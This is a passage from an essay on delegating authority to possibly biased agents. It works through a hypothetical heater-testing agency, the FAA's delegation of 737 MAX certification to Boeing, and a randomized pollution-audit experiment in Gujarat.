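The agency can begin with decisions the candidate made against its own interest, such as blocking a product from its largest client. It has some reason to expect such conduct to persist. *Individual Heterogeneity and Cultural Attitudes in Credence Goods Provision* (2020) examined needless detours by New York taxi drivers, whose passengers often can't tell which route they need. Drivers took detours either almost always or almost never. But a testing firm, unlike a taxi driver on an ordinary shift, may be building a record to show a future employer. An exploitative firm could block a small manufacturer's heater, lose a $5,000 fee, and cite the episode when it bids for a post worth millions. The agency should therefore ask for a complete list of decisions, choose cases from it, and compare what each one cost the firm with what the post is worth. It should give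 most weight to decisions made before the firm could have known the post would exist.

References from manufacturers that the firm ruled against are more useful than references from satisfied clients, since a corrupt tester can satisfy its clients too. A manufacturer that lost a case and still calls the testing fair has less reason to flatter. An exploitative firm could pass this check by arranging with a friendly manufacturer to reject an obsolete model in exchange for a good reference. It could also steer the agency towards manufacturers that hope for leniency next time. The agency can make both harder by choosing the referees itself and asking them about facts, such as whether the firm showed them its readings and whether anyone hinted that giving it other work would help. An angry reference proves little, because a strict tester will anger several manufacturers.

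The agency should then find out who owns the firm, who lends it money, which clients provide most of its income, and where its senior staff go when they leave. Some ties are public, as Accenture's are with Anthropic. An exploitative firm would hold its interests through a relative or a shell company, or would arrange to receive its reward later, perhaps as an informally promised job that appears in no register. The agency can therefore include a contract term barring the firm, its owners and its senior testers from working for any heater manufacturer during the appointment and for two years afterwards. Accepting this term reduces an aligned firm's income somewhat, but it removes the reward that made the post attractive to an exploitative firm.

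Finally, the agency can set trial cases with known answers. It might borrow an engineer to prepare 20 heaters, ten of them faulty, and ask each candidate to sort them. Including sound heaters prevents a firm from passing by blocking everything. A careless firm that misses 30% of faults has less than a 3% chance of finding all ten. A competent but exploitative firm passes easily, because it has nothing to gain by lying about these heaters. Trial cases therefore expose incompetence, which the other three checks may miss, but reveal little about motive unless the candidate is tempted to lie and doesn't know it is being tested. The agency can arrange those conditions more easily with covert tests after it appoints the firm.

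When a firm passes all four checks, the agency should ask whether one piece of preparation could have been enough to pass them all. A friendly manufacturer might supply both the product that the firm blocked and the glowing reference, and the reference would then add almost no evidence. Records from several unrelated manufacturers, going back many years, would be much harder to fake.

### What happens when firms learn the test

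Suppose the agency adopts the ban on working for manufacturers, and expects 90% of aligned firms but only 20% of exploitative ones to accept it. As before, 80 of every 100 candidates are aligned, so 72 aligned firms and four exploitative ones would accept. A firm that accepts has a 72 in 76 chance of being aligned, which raises the agency's confidence from 80% to about 95%. A firm's claim to share the agency's goals raised that confidence by only about one percentage point.

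The agency's confidence in firms that accept the term will fall if exploitative firms find a way round the ban. They might learn, for instance, that manufacturers can pay a consultancy owned by the founder's brother. They would then give up less by accepting the term, even though its wording hasn't changed. Once 80% of exploitative firms are willing to accept, 16 of them join the 72 aligned firms, and an acceptance raises the agency's confidence that a firm is aligned only to about 82%.

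| | Before exploitative firms learn | After 80% of them accept |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned firms accepting | 72 | 72 |
| Exploitative firms accepting | 4 | 16 |
| Chance that a firm that accepts is aligned | 95% | 82% |
| Chance that a firm that refuses is aligned | 33% | 67% |

The change in what a refusal means is just as important. At first, two-thirds of the firms that refuse the term are exploitative, but later two-thirds are aligned, so the term turns away more good firms than bad ones. If 90% of exploitative firms came to accept it, the agency would learn nothing from firms' answers.

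How often candidates fake shared goals depends partly on the agency screening them. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) models a contest in which the amount of mimicry and the effort spent detecting it affect each other. In the model, the level of mimicry depends on how much the targets care about catching mimics, rather than on how much the mimics stand to gain. If mimics became rare, a target that cared little would stop checking, and mimics would multiply until checking was worthwhile again. A target with a great deal to lose keeps checking even when mimics are rare, which keeps them rare. When the stakes are very high, even moderately accurate detection can keep mimicry low.

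This is encouraging for an agency that fears dangerous heaters, but only if it keeps tracing payments to relatives and consultancies after the term has begun to look successful and it is finding almost none. It also needs to know roughly how many firms are evading the ban. The number of firms that accept can be misleading, because in the example it rises from 76 to 88 as the term loses its value.

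### The cost of turning away good firms

From the start, the agency loses eight of its 80 aligned candidates because of the ban. Whether the ban is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad appointment does and how easily the agency can find another candidate. Suppose an exploitative appointment does $10 million of harm on average, and each refusal costs the agency $1 million in delay. If the agency appoints the first firm it meets and imposes no ban, it expects to lose $2 million. With the ban, it expects to lose about $0.8 million before exploitative firms learn to evade it, and a little under $2 million afterwards. If each refusal cost $4 million instead, the agency would do better to drop the ban once firms had learned to evade it.

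Each additional term drives away more aligned firms. Suppose the agency imposes three terms, each of which 90% of aligned firms and 80% of exploitative firms accept, and a firm's answer to one doesn't affect its answers to the others. Together, the terms would drive away 27% of aligned firms, while the agency's confidence that a firm accepting all three is aligned would rise by only five percentage points, to 85%. In a field with only a few dozen organisations, such as AI evaluation, this might leave the agency with no suitable firm.

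The firms that drop out may also tend to be the poorer ones. A $500,000 liability could ruin a small company, however careful it is, but would only be a nuisance to a large one. A two-year ban on industry work deters specialists with few other potential employers. Because such terms partly select for wealth, rich exploitative firms will pass them. Scaling the liability to a firm's size would reduce this effect, provided that the amount still exceeded what the firm could gain by cheating.

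Even screening that works perfectly burdens the good candidates. In Rothschild and Stiglitz's model, safe customers go without full cover only because risky ones exist, and the risky customers are no better off for it. Rothschild and Stiglitz also found that separate contracts for the two groups may not last in a competitive market when risky customers are few, because an insurer can then profit by offering one contract that both groups prefer. A rival could undermine that contract by luring away the safe customers. An agency competing with others for testing firms might face similar pressure to relax its terms if nearly all the firms were honest.

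The agency can limit the burden on good candidates by requiring no more than it needs to identify them. In Spence's example, education requirements of 1.1 and 1.9 sort applicants equally well, but the first costs a productive applicant 0.55 and the second 0.95. The agency won't know the exact minimum, so it should leave some margin, but it shouldn't assume that a stricter requirement is a better test.

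It would also help for the agency to have some expertise of its own. In *Signaling to Experts*, Kurlat and Scheuer (2020) extended Spence's model to employers who can judge applicants directly, though imperfectly and with varying skill. Some good applicants then skip the costly signal, and the better-informed employers hire them anyway. The agency could employ one experienced heater engineer to question candidates about their methods. It still could not test heaters itself, but it could relax a term for a small firm whose work the engineer found convincing.

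The agency should also follow up some of the firms that refuse its terms. It could test a few of them on minor jobs that another laboratory will repeat. Without such trials, it would learn only about the firms it appointed, and could believe for years that every firm that refused would have been a bad choice.

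## How much authority to hand over, and how to take it back

Once the heater firm passes screening, the agency must decide how much authority to give it. Giving the firm more authority lets the agency benefit more from the firm's knowledge, but also makes the firm's bias more harmful.

### When delegating beats deciding alone

In the earlier example of pressure limits, safe values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the firm wants every limit to be 0.1 too high. The agency expects to lose 1/12, or about 0.083, if it decides alone and sets every limit at 0.5, but only 0.01 if it lets the firm decide. The expected loss from full delegation is the square of the firm's bias, so delegating fully is better for the agency than deciding alone whenever the bias is below about 0.29, the square root of 1/12.

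The agency also does better by letting this firm decide than by asking it for advice. In Crawford and Sobel's model, a firm with this bias can credibly report only "low" or "high", which leaves the agency with a loss of 0.031. A firm that sets the limit itself doesn't need to persuade anybody, so it can use everything it has measured. Dessein (2002) showed in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* that a principal does better to delegate than to seek advice as long as the conflict of interest is not too large compared with the principal's uncertainty. In the heater example, delegation is better at every bias for which advice carries any information.

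However, safety decisions are often a choice between yes and no, and *Accept or Reject* reaches a different result for those. Suppose the agency wants to clear any heater with a safe value above 0.5, and the firm would clear any above 0.4. If the firm only advises, it will recommend every heater above 0.4. Those heaters have an average safe value of 0.7, so an agency that knows nothing else does best to follow the recommendation. It then clears heaters between 0.4 and 0.5 that it would want to block, but the firm would clear the same heaters if it had the final say. In this model, an agency that clears or blocks whole products therefore loses nothing by keeping the formal right to decide, and it can use that right if it later learns something for itself.

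### Capping what the firm may choose

The agency can also let the firm set limits but forbid the highest ones. Economists call this *limited delegation*, and Bengt Holmström began its formal study in the 1970s.

For a firm with a bias of 0.1, the best cap is 0.9. The firm always wants 0.1 more than the safe value, so the cap affects only heaters with safe values above 0.8. The average safe value of those heaters is 0.9, so a limit of 0.9 is right for them on average. The other 80% of heaters still get limits that are 0.1 too high, which adds 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.008, to the agency's expected loss. The capped heaters add about 0.0007, for a total of about 0.0087, compared with 0.0100 without a cap.

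The saving is small here because the bias is small. In general, the best cap for a bias of *b* is 1 − *b*, and the agency's loss is *b*² − 4*b*³/3. At a bias of 0.3, a cap makes delegation worthwhile when it otherwise would not be:

| Firm's bias | Agency decides alone | Firm advises | Firm decides | Firm decides under the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
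| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

At a bias of 0.5, the best cap is also 0.5. The firm would choose the cap for every heater, so the agency would gain nothing by delegating.

The firm could offset any deduction from its reports by exaggerating more, but it has no similar way round a ceiling.

### When one firm in five is exploitative

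So far the agency has known the firm's bias. Suppose instead that it has the same odds as before screening: an 80% chance that the firm is aligned, with no bias, and a 20% chance that it is exploitative, with a bias of *B*. Full delegation then leads to no loss if the firm is aligned and a loss of *B*² if it is exploitative, so the expected loss is 0.2*B*². This is less than 1/12 as long as *B* is below about 0.65.

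The agency would still seem to do better by delegating than by deciding alone even if an exploitative firm added 0.6 to every safe value, a surprisingly large bias on a scale of length 1.

A cap helps much more when the agency doubts the firm's type. Suppose the exploitative firm wants the highest limit it can get. Without a cap, it could do unlimited harm. The best cap, about 0.69, holds the agency's expected loss to about 0.032, compared with 0.083 if the agency decided alone. To choose this cap, the agency needs a reasonable estimate of how likely it is to have appointed an exploitative firm, but it doesn't need to know how biased that firm would be.

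These results rest on the strong assumptions that the firm knows every safe value perfectly and at no cost, that the safe values are spread evenly, and that the agency can enforce the cap. They also require an exploitative firm to have the same bias every time, whereas a clever one might behave well on most heaters and cheat on a few. The last assumption is that the agency loses as much from a limit that is too low as from one that is too high by the same amount, although a low limit only wastes some of a heater's capacity and a high one can burst it.

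The most dangerous assumption is that losses grow with the square of the error. Under it, an error of 0.6 is 36 times as bad as an error of 0.1. But if the smaller error causes a few leaks and the larger one blows up a block of flats, the larger one is far more than 36 times as bad.

Suppose that any limit more than 0.5 above the safe value causes explosions, which add 10 units to the agency's loss. An exploitative firm with a bias of 0.6 would cause them every time. Under squared losses alone, delegating has an expected loss of 0.072, which looks slightly better than deciding alone. But with a 20% chance that the firm is exploitative, explosions add 2 to that expected loss. Deciding alone never causes explosions, because a limit of 0.5 can never be more than 0.5 too high. Deciding alone would be better even if explosions added only 0.06 units.

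The agency can use the firm's knowledge without running this risk by keeping 0.5 as the standard limit and allowing the firm only to lower it. The exploitative firm would then leave every limit at 0.5, which the agency would have chosen anyway, while the aligned firm would lower the limit for weak heaters. The expected loss is 0.05, so the agency does better than it would alone and never causes an explosion. The same reasoning supports giving an inspector a veto. This arrangement protects the agency only from a firm that is too lenient, since a firm paid by a rival manufacturer could use the same power to hold back sound heaters.

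The agency might instead let the firm decide but keep a veto. Dessein found that this usually leaves the principal worse off than full delegation, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This is probably because a firm that expects a veto adjusts its proposals to avoid one, and so reveals less of what it knows. But a 20% chance that the firm is willing to cause explosions for profit is an extreme conflict, so the agency has good reason to keep its veto.

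### Allies and experts

Political scientists use the term *ally principle* for the rule that a principal should give more authority to a delegate whose goals are closer to its own. The heater example supports the rule because, as the firm's bias grows, the agency loses more and the best cap gets tighter.

The rule assumes that the candidates are equally competent. Suppose one firm has no bias but uses poor instruments, so its limits are typically off by 0.15 in either direction. Its average squared error is about 0.023, more than twice the 0.01 that the agency loses by delegating to the accurate firm with a bias of 0.1. If safety were the only concern, the agency should give the decision to the firm that slightly favors the manufacturers. With explosions at stake, it would also need to know how often each firm makes very large errors.

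The principle is also of little use to a principal that delegates to gain credibility. A manufacturer that has a close ally test its heaters may get sound advice, but this will not reassure the public. In other cases, a principal may gain by deliberately choosing a delegate whose goals differ from its own. For example, *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* finds that for some degrees of conflict, a minister does better to keep the decision and receive a biased junior official's advice through a senior official with the opposite bias.

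The agency also has to know who its allies are, and an exploitative firm will try to look like an ally because allies get more authority.

### The right to decide and the knowledge to use it

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a principal and an agent who must choose among projects whose merits neither knows at first. Each can put effort into finding out. If the principal learns the merits, it picks the project it likes best. If only the agent does, the agent proposes the one it prefers and the principal approves it, because a blind choice could be much worse. In that case the agent has real authority, even though the principal keeps formal authority.

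Keeping formal authority also has a drawback, because an agent that expects the principal to overrule it has less reason to investigate. Suppose the agency must choose a plan for repairing a faulty valve, and most plans would make matters worse. The agency values its own favourite plan at 1 and the firm's favourite at 0.8. The firm values its own favourite at 1 and the agency's at only 0.25. If the firm were sure of getting its way, it would work hard enough to have an 80% chance of finding out which plans are good. Its effort is proportional to what it would gain by finding out.

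Now suppose the agency employs an engineer who has a 50% chance of finding the answer. If the agency keeps the decision, the firm's work is useless half the time, so the firm's chance of finding the answer falls to 40%. If the firm decides, its chance is 70% rather than 80%, because it gets some benefit from the engineer's work when its own fails. The agency's expected value is 0.66 if it keeps the decision and 0.71 if it delegates.

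| Agency's chance of finding the answer | Firm's chance if agency decides | Firm's chance if firm decides | Value to agency if it decides | Value to agency if firm decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 40% | 70% | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 90% | 8% | 62% | 0.91 | 0.84 |

Keeping the right to decide makes no difference to an agency that knows nothing, while an agency that usually knows the answer should keep it. An agency that falls between these two may do better to give up the right, because the firm will then work harder, and that extra effort is worth more than the chance to overrule the firm.

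This argument supports letting the firm choose its methods, but not leaving it unsupervised. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with cases such as embezzlement, where both sides already know what misconduct looks like and more checking improves the agent's behaviour. If the firm has agreed to test ten valves, the agency can check that it tested ten without discouraging it from looking for a better test.

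More effort may also go into the wrong questions. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* (Deimen and Szalay, 2016) models an expert who chooses what to learn about its own interests and the principal's. The expert studied only what mattered to itself when it had the power to decide, but also studied what mattered to the principal when it had to persuade the principal. With its new authority, the heater firm might therefore study which plan is cheapest for manufacturers. The agency can guard against this by specifying what the firm must find out before it decides.

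Aghion and Tirole also show that a delegate whose goals are far from the principal's may withhold information that would help the principal investigate, because a well-informed principal is more likely to overrule it. A principal with too many decisions to study is in an even weaker position, because it has to approve most of what it receives.

### What the FAA delegated to Boeing

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had formal authority over the design of Boeing's 737 MAX, but Boeing had most of the information. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. MCAS could act without a command from the pilots, and it relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measure the angle between the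 wing and the oncoming air.

The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the fullest account of the delegation. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation that drew on company emails, FAA records and interviews.

The FAA has relied on delegates for more than 50 years. It used to appoint individual engineers, some of them company employees, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization, or ODA, under which it authorises whole companies to do certification work. Boeing then appointed and managed about 1,500 "authorised representatives", who acted for the FAA but were paid and supervised by Boeing. Unlike the heater firm, which is a separate company from the manufacturers it judges, these representatives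 were judging their own employer's work.

The FAA intended to delegate well-understood, low-risk work so that its own engineers could concentrate on designs that were new or critical to safety. This was sensible because losing control over routine decisions carries the least risk. On the 737 MAX, the FAA began by delegating 28 of 87 certification tasks. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. The additional tasks included reviewing safety documents for MCAS, a job the FAA had at first kept for itself.

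The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. An international panel that reviewed the certification found that the office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new to the work. The panel warned that FAA engineers might have lacked the technical insight to judge compliance because they had been so little involved. Delegating the work had reduced the expertise the FAA needed to supervise it.

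### What the FAA did not know

The committee describes several occasions on which Boeing's representatives knew something important about MCAS and the FAA did not:

- In 2013, a representative approved a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. An internal email warned that calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact".
- In March 2016, Boeing redesigned MCAS and gave it more power over the aircraft. It did not update the relevant certification plans, and the FAA office overseeing Boeing learned of the change only after the first crash.
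- In June 2016, a representative asked what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing made small adjustments and decided that no requirement had been broken. Nobody told the FAA about the concern.
- Several representatives knew that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS, and had called the result "catastrophic". They did not pass this on because no rule required them to.

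Boeing disputes the committee's reading of the 2013 episode, saying the staff involved had simply agreed to keep using the name MCAS. The committee replied that the same record shows the staff would use the name only inside the company.

Boeing had a strong financial reason to avoid a full review. CBS News reported that simulator training for pilots could have cost the company up to $400 million on its Southwest Airlines contract alone. Boeing's behaviour fits Aghion and Tirole's point about communication, since a better-informed FAA would have been more likely to demand changes or training.

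The FAA's rule for dividing the work also had a serious flaw. The FAA meant to keep anything new and critical, but it depended on Boeing to tell it which systems those were. A delegate that controls this information can influence how much authority it has. The heater agency would have the same problem if it reserved unusual heaters for itself but let the firm say which ones were unusual. The agency could avoid this with a test it can apply itself, such as whether a heater contains any part that the previous model did not.

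The evidence doesn't suggest that the representatives were exploitative. Some of them raised concerns inside Boeing, but colleagues explained those concerns away. In a Boeing survey in November 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded reported possible "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The two managers who had run the 737 MAX programme told the committee that they knew of the survey, but they dismissed the idea that undue pressure was a significant problem.

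A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that representatives used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. He said that check was gone under the newer system. Boeing's managers and advisers also stood between the representatives and the FAA's specialists. This saved the FAA from answering many routine questions but made it harder for a worried engineer to reach someone outside the company.

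The committee accuses the FAA of being captured as well. It found cases in which senior FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts, including one over protecting the 737 MAX's rudder cables. In an FAA survey, 54% of respondents in the certification service thought the agency did not delegate appropriately. Only about a quarter of staff in the wider safety organisation answered, and dissatisfied employees may have been more likely to respond.

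### The defence of delegation

Both the FAA and Boeing have suggested that the 737 MAX's certification complied with the rules. The FAA also pointed to its safety record. US airlines had only one passenger death in roughly 90 million flights from 2010 to 2018. Aviation authorities in other countries delegate certification work too.

The impressive record is weak evidence about the ODA, because airliners stay in service for decades and most of those flights were on aircraft whose designs regulators had approved before the new system was fully in place. The committee thinks the good record made both Boeing and the FAA complacent. It also regards the claim of compliance as an argument against the system, since a compliant aircraft crashed twice.

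A better defence is that the FAA has no practical alternative. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* (2026), a travel blogger's article in favour of delegation, reports about 400 FAA certification engineers and at least 40,000 engineers at Boeing. The FAA could not repeat Boeing's work without recruiting a large part of Boeing's staff. If it tried to review everything with its current staff, it would have less time for the systems most likely to kill someone.

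This justifies delegating a great deal, but not the particular tasks the FAA gave up. According to the international panel, if FAA specialists had known the details of MCAS, they would probably have seen that it could overpower the other flight controls. A few good engineers, rather than thousands, could have reviewed this one new system more thoroughly if Boeing had been required to tell them what had changed.

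Congress took roughly this approach in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, which kept delegation but reformed it. The Act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without the pilot's input. The FAA must approve the representatives a company picks, and supervisors who interfere with their work face penalties. Before the FAA delegates decisions on critical features, it must review the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

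### What the FAA took back and what it returned

The FAA withdrew only part of Boeing's authority. In November 2019, it took back the right to issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft, which confirm that a finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to operate. In 2022, it did the same for the 787 because of production faults. It had first taken back the right for four individual 787s and, according to the Daily Times' *New Boeing 787 inspections signal tougher FAA oversight*, said that it could add others if needed.

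Inspecting finished aircraft would not have exposed the danger in MCAS, because the software was part of the approved design. It might have revealed that most 737 MAX aircraft left the factory without a working sensor warning that the approved design required. Taking back the job of issuing final certificates was probably the FAA's quickest option, since its inspectors already knew how to do it. Taking back 79 design tasks with 24 engineers would have been much harder.

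Returning the authority was also difficult. View from the Wing reports that FAA officials tried to restore it in August 2023, and that the US Department of Transportation's inspector general later found they had used no objective criteria. Problems in 737 inspections were increasing at the time, and the case for the 787 rested on only three inspections. The attempt stopped after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024.

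Two inquiries later that year found continuing weaknesses. A staff memo for the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) noted that some Boeing workers could inspect their own work. In October, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) called those processes "Not Effective". According to the Anchorage Daily News' *FAA's failing system of monitoring Boeing blasted by federal watchdog* (2024), FAA policy required only 18 audits a year to cover Boeing and all its suppliers. The FAA did more than that, but it had not made sure that Boeing solved its problems with suppliers.

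The FAA was more careful the next time. It told the Senate Commerce Committee in a letter that it would make sure Boeing's production system was stable before considering whether to return the authority. From 29 September 2025, the FAA (2025) let Boeing issue certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with the agency. After eight months, the FAA (2026) reported "comparable production quality findings" in both sets of weeks. It let Boeing issue all the certificates for both aircraft from 20 July 2026, while continuing its own audits and inspections. It had already renewed Boeing's wider ODA for three years in May 2025.

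Alternating weeks was a good idea because the same factory supplied the aircraft for both groups of inspectors. If Boeing's inspectors had been much more lenient than the FAA's, they would probably have recorded fewer faults. But the FAA published no figures with its decision and did not say how close the findings had to be to count as comparable. Boeing's inspectors also knew which weeks were theirs and that the FAA would compare the results. This gave them a strong reason to be strict during the trial, so the FAA will need to keep checking their work now that the trial has ended.

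### Preparing to withdraw authority

The heater agency can learn from this before it appoints anyone. It can take authority back later only if it still has people who understand the work, someone else who can do it, and rules for when to act.

Expertise is the easiest of these to lose, because nobody notices its absence while the firm performs well. The agency could have its own engineers assess one type of heater from start to finish. They might be slower than the firm and sometimes less accurate, but they would remain able to read its reports critically and to train others if the agency had to take over. The agency should also keep its own copies of the firm's readings and test procedures, so that a successor would have something to work from if the firm lost its authority.

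Having a replacement ready makes the threat of withdrawal believable. The earlier example put the average harm from an exploitative firm at $10 million. Suppose that dismissing the firm would cost $6 million, mostly in delayed products. Ignoring the risk that the replacement is also bad, the agency should dismiss the firm only if it thinks the chance that the firm is exploitative is above 60%. If another laboratory is ready to take over and the cost falls to $3 million, that threshold drops to 30%.

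This greatly affects how much evidence the agency needs. It began with a 20% chance that the firm was exploitative. To reach 60%, it would need evidence six times as likely to come from an exploitative firm as from an aligned one, compared with only 1.7 times as likely to reach 30%. A firm that knows it is hard to replace also knows that it can get away with more. The agency could give a second laboratory a small share of the work from the start, even if this costs more, so that the laboratory has trained staff and equipment when the agency needs them.

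Aghion and Tirole call this kind of arrangement contingent delegation. The agent may act without asking, and the principal can stop it later, but only at a cost. The principal therefore tolerates small disagreements and steps in when the stakes are high. The agent keeps more of its initiative than if it needed permission every time. This suits the heater agency if it can stop sales before many people are hurt, but it doesn't help against a harm that happens all at once.

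The agency should set the triggers for taking back authority in advance, because acting later will be hard. By then it will depend on the firm, and dismissing the firm would mean admitting a bad choice. Each incident may also seem too small to justify the disruption. By 2015 the FAA had 13 open enforcement investigations against Boeing, many of them about known problems that the company had failed to correct. The FAA settled for $12 million, with up to $24 million more if Boeing did not improve. *The Washington Post* reported in 2019 that Boeing had missed some of its obligations and that the FAA had not imposed the further penalties. The FAA was slow with individuals as well. In one case, it took more than three years to remove a delegate after first becoming concerned about his work.

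The agency's contract could say that the firm loses authority over a class of heaters if it conceals a failed test, if a manufacturer buys a stake in it, or if another laboratory overturns more than an agreed number of its clearances. A fault the firm reports promptly shouldn't count against it in the same way, or the firm will learn not to report faults. The contract should also require the firm to report anything that might change the agency's mind, even if no specific rule covers it. Boeing's representatives had no such duty when they learned how slowly a test pilot had reacted to MCAS.

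Automatic triggers will sometimes punish an honest firm. The agency can reduce the damage by suspending authority and investigating before it makes the loss permanent. It can also limit the suspension to the products in question, as the FAA did when it started with four 787s. The contract that sets the triggers should also set the conditions for getting authority back, including how many decisions the agency will review and how closely its findings must match the firm's. If the agency leaves these conditions until later, it may have to negotiate them when it badly needs the firm back.

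The firm's authority should expire on a fixed date unless the agency renews it. The firm then has to justify keeping its authority, and the agency can end the arrangement without proving misconduct. Boeing's Organization Designation Authorization, for example, expires after three years. An expiry date will do little good if renewal becomes routine, so the agency should have a replacement for the firm ready before then. Otherwise it will have no real choice but to renew.

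## Who chooses the delegate and who pays

The heater agency, which wants safe heaters, hires the testing firm itself and can decline to renew its contract. Most auditors, by contrast, are chosen and paid by the company they inspect, which can replace them the next year. A field experiment in India measured how much changes when someone else hires the auditors.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm's staff had to visit the plant in three seasons, measure the pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and report the results to the state's pollution regulator.

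*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) explains that the scheme had strict rules on paper. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify it for inaccurate reports. But plants paid only about $480 per audit on average, while an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly $800. At the average price paid, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

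Working with the regulator, the researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two regions and randomly chose about half of them for a new system in 2009 and 2010. It made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, whatever it reported.
- Engineering colleges re-audited a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which plants the colleges would visit.
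- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-audits. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end, the colleges also re-tested a sample of plants that still hired their own auditors, without warning those auditors. Auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit under the old system, and roughly 5% under the new one.

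Under the old system, auditors reported airborne particles within the limit at 93% of plants, but re-tests found 59% of plants above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just under the limit, compared with 19% of the re-tests. An auditor making up a reading would have reason to choose one in this band, because the plant would pass without looking unusually clean. The new system reduced the share of auditors' readings in the band to 39%, but only 14% of re-tests fell there, so auditors probably still made up some readings.

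Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the new system. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing bad firms with good ones. If the regulator had screened firms more carefully instead of changing the system, it might have rejected many that reported fairly accurately once the plants no longer hired them.

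The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. The estimated fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the effect. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate dropped to between 0.11 and 0.14.

The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. Those plants had the most reason to fear an honest report. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's power, compared with fewer than 10% when pollution was below one and a half times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed a plant's behavior only where the regulator was likely to act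 on them.

### Which change deserves the credit

Every plant in the new system got all four changes, so the experiment shows that they worked in combination but can't show how much any one of them contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately.

The evidence for the separate effects of pay for accuracy and re-audits is weaker. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. The researchers didn't randomise the timing, so something else could have changed at the same time. Re-audits may also have had an effect of their own. Late in the experiment, audit firms that had recently had a re-audit at an old-system plant reported more accurately at those plants, apparently because they realised that checks could happen there too.

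Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay would have done much by itself, since an auditor whom nobody checks can keep the extra money without doing better work. Their figures support this. Doing the work properly cost about $520 more per audit than inventing the readings, but the most accurate auditors earned only $350 more than the least accurate, so on average the bonus didn't cover the extra cost. Auditors probably also feared losing their certificates or their place in the new system.

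The heater firm illustrates why the parts depend on each other. Suppose a manufacturer hires the firm, and the work will bring in $50,000 of profit a year for four more years, or $200,000 in total. If the firm blocks a dangerous heater, the manufacturer has a 50% chance of going elsewhere, so blocking costs the firm $100,000 on average. If the firm clears the heater, it has a 5% chance of being exposed and paying a $500,000 penalty, for an expected cost of $25,000. A selfish firm would therefore clear the heater unless the agency raised the chance of exposure above 20%.

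If the agency assigns the firm and pays it a flat fee, the firm loses no money by blocking the heater, so even a 5% chance of exposure is enough to deter it from approving it. To change that, the manufacturer would have to offer a bribe worth more than $25,000 to the firm, or more than $100,000 if the chance of exposure were 20%. Re-audits therefore make bribery expensive, while assignment removes the firm's incentive to be lenient, even without a bribe, to win repeat business. The fee must also cover the cost of the tests, or the firm will have to skip some.

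The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors. They roughly estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300.

### How sincere auditors drift

Many of Gujarat's auditors must have known their reports were false, because they made up readings. Sincere auditors can also come to favour their clients. Moore, Tetlock, Tanlu and Bazerman (2006) call this *moral seduction* in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*. They argue that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them, because pressure to slant a conclusion builds gradually and works largely through unconscious bias.

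People tend to accept evidence for a welcome conclusion quickly and look hard for faults in evidence against it. Suppose the heater firm finds a valve that opens slightly late, and the manufacturer's engineer suggests that the gauge was cold. That might be true, and the firm wants to keep the client, so it accepts the explanation. The next year a valve opens a little later still, and the firm compares it with the one it passed before. The firm never lies, and it could sincerely swear that it has been impartial.

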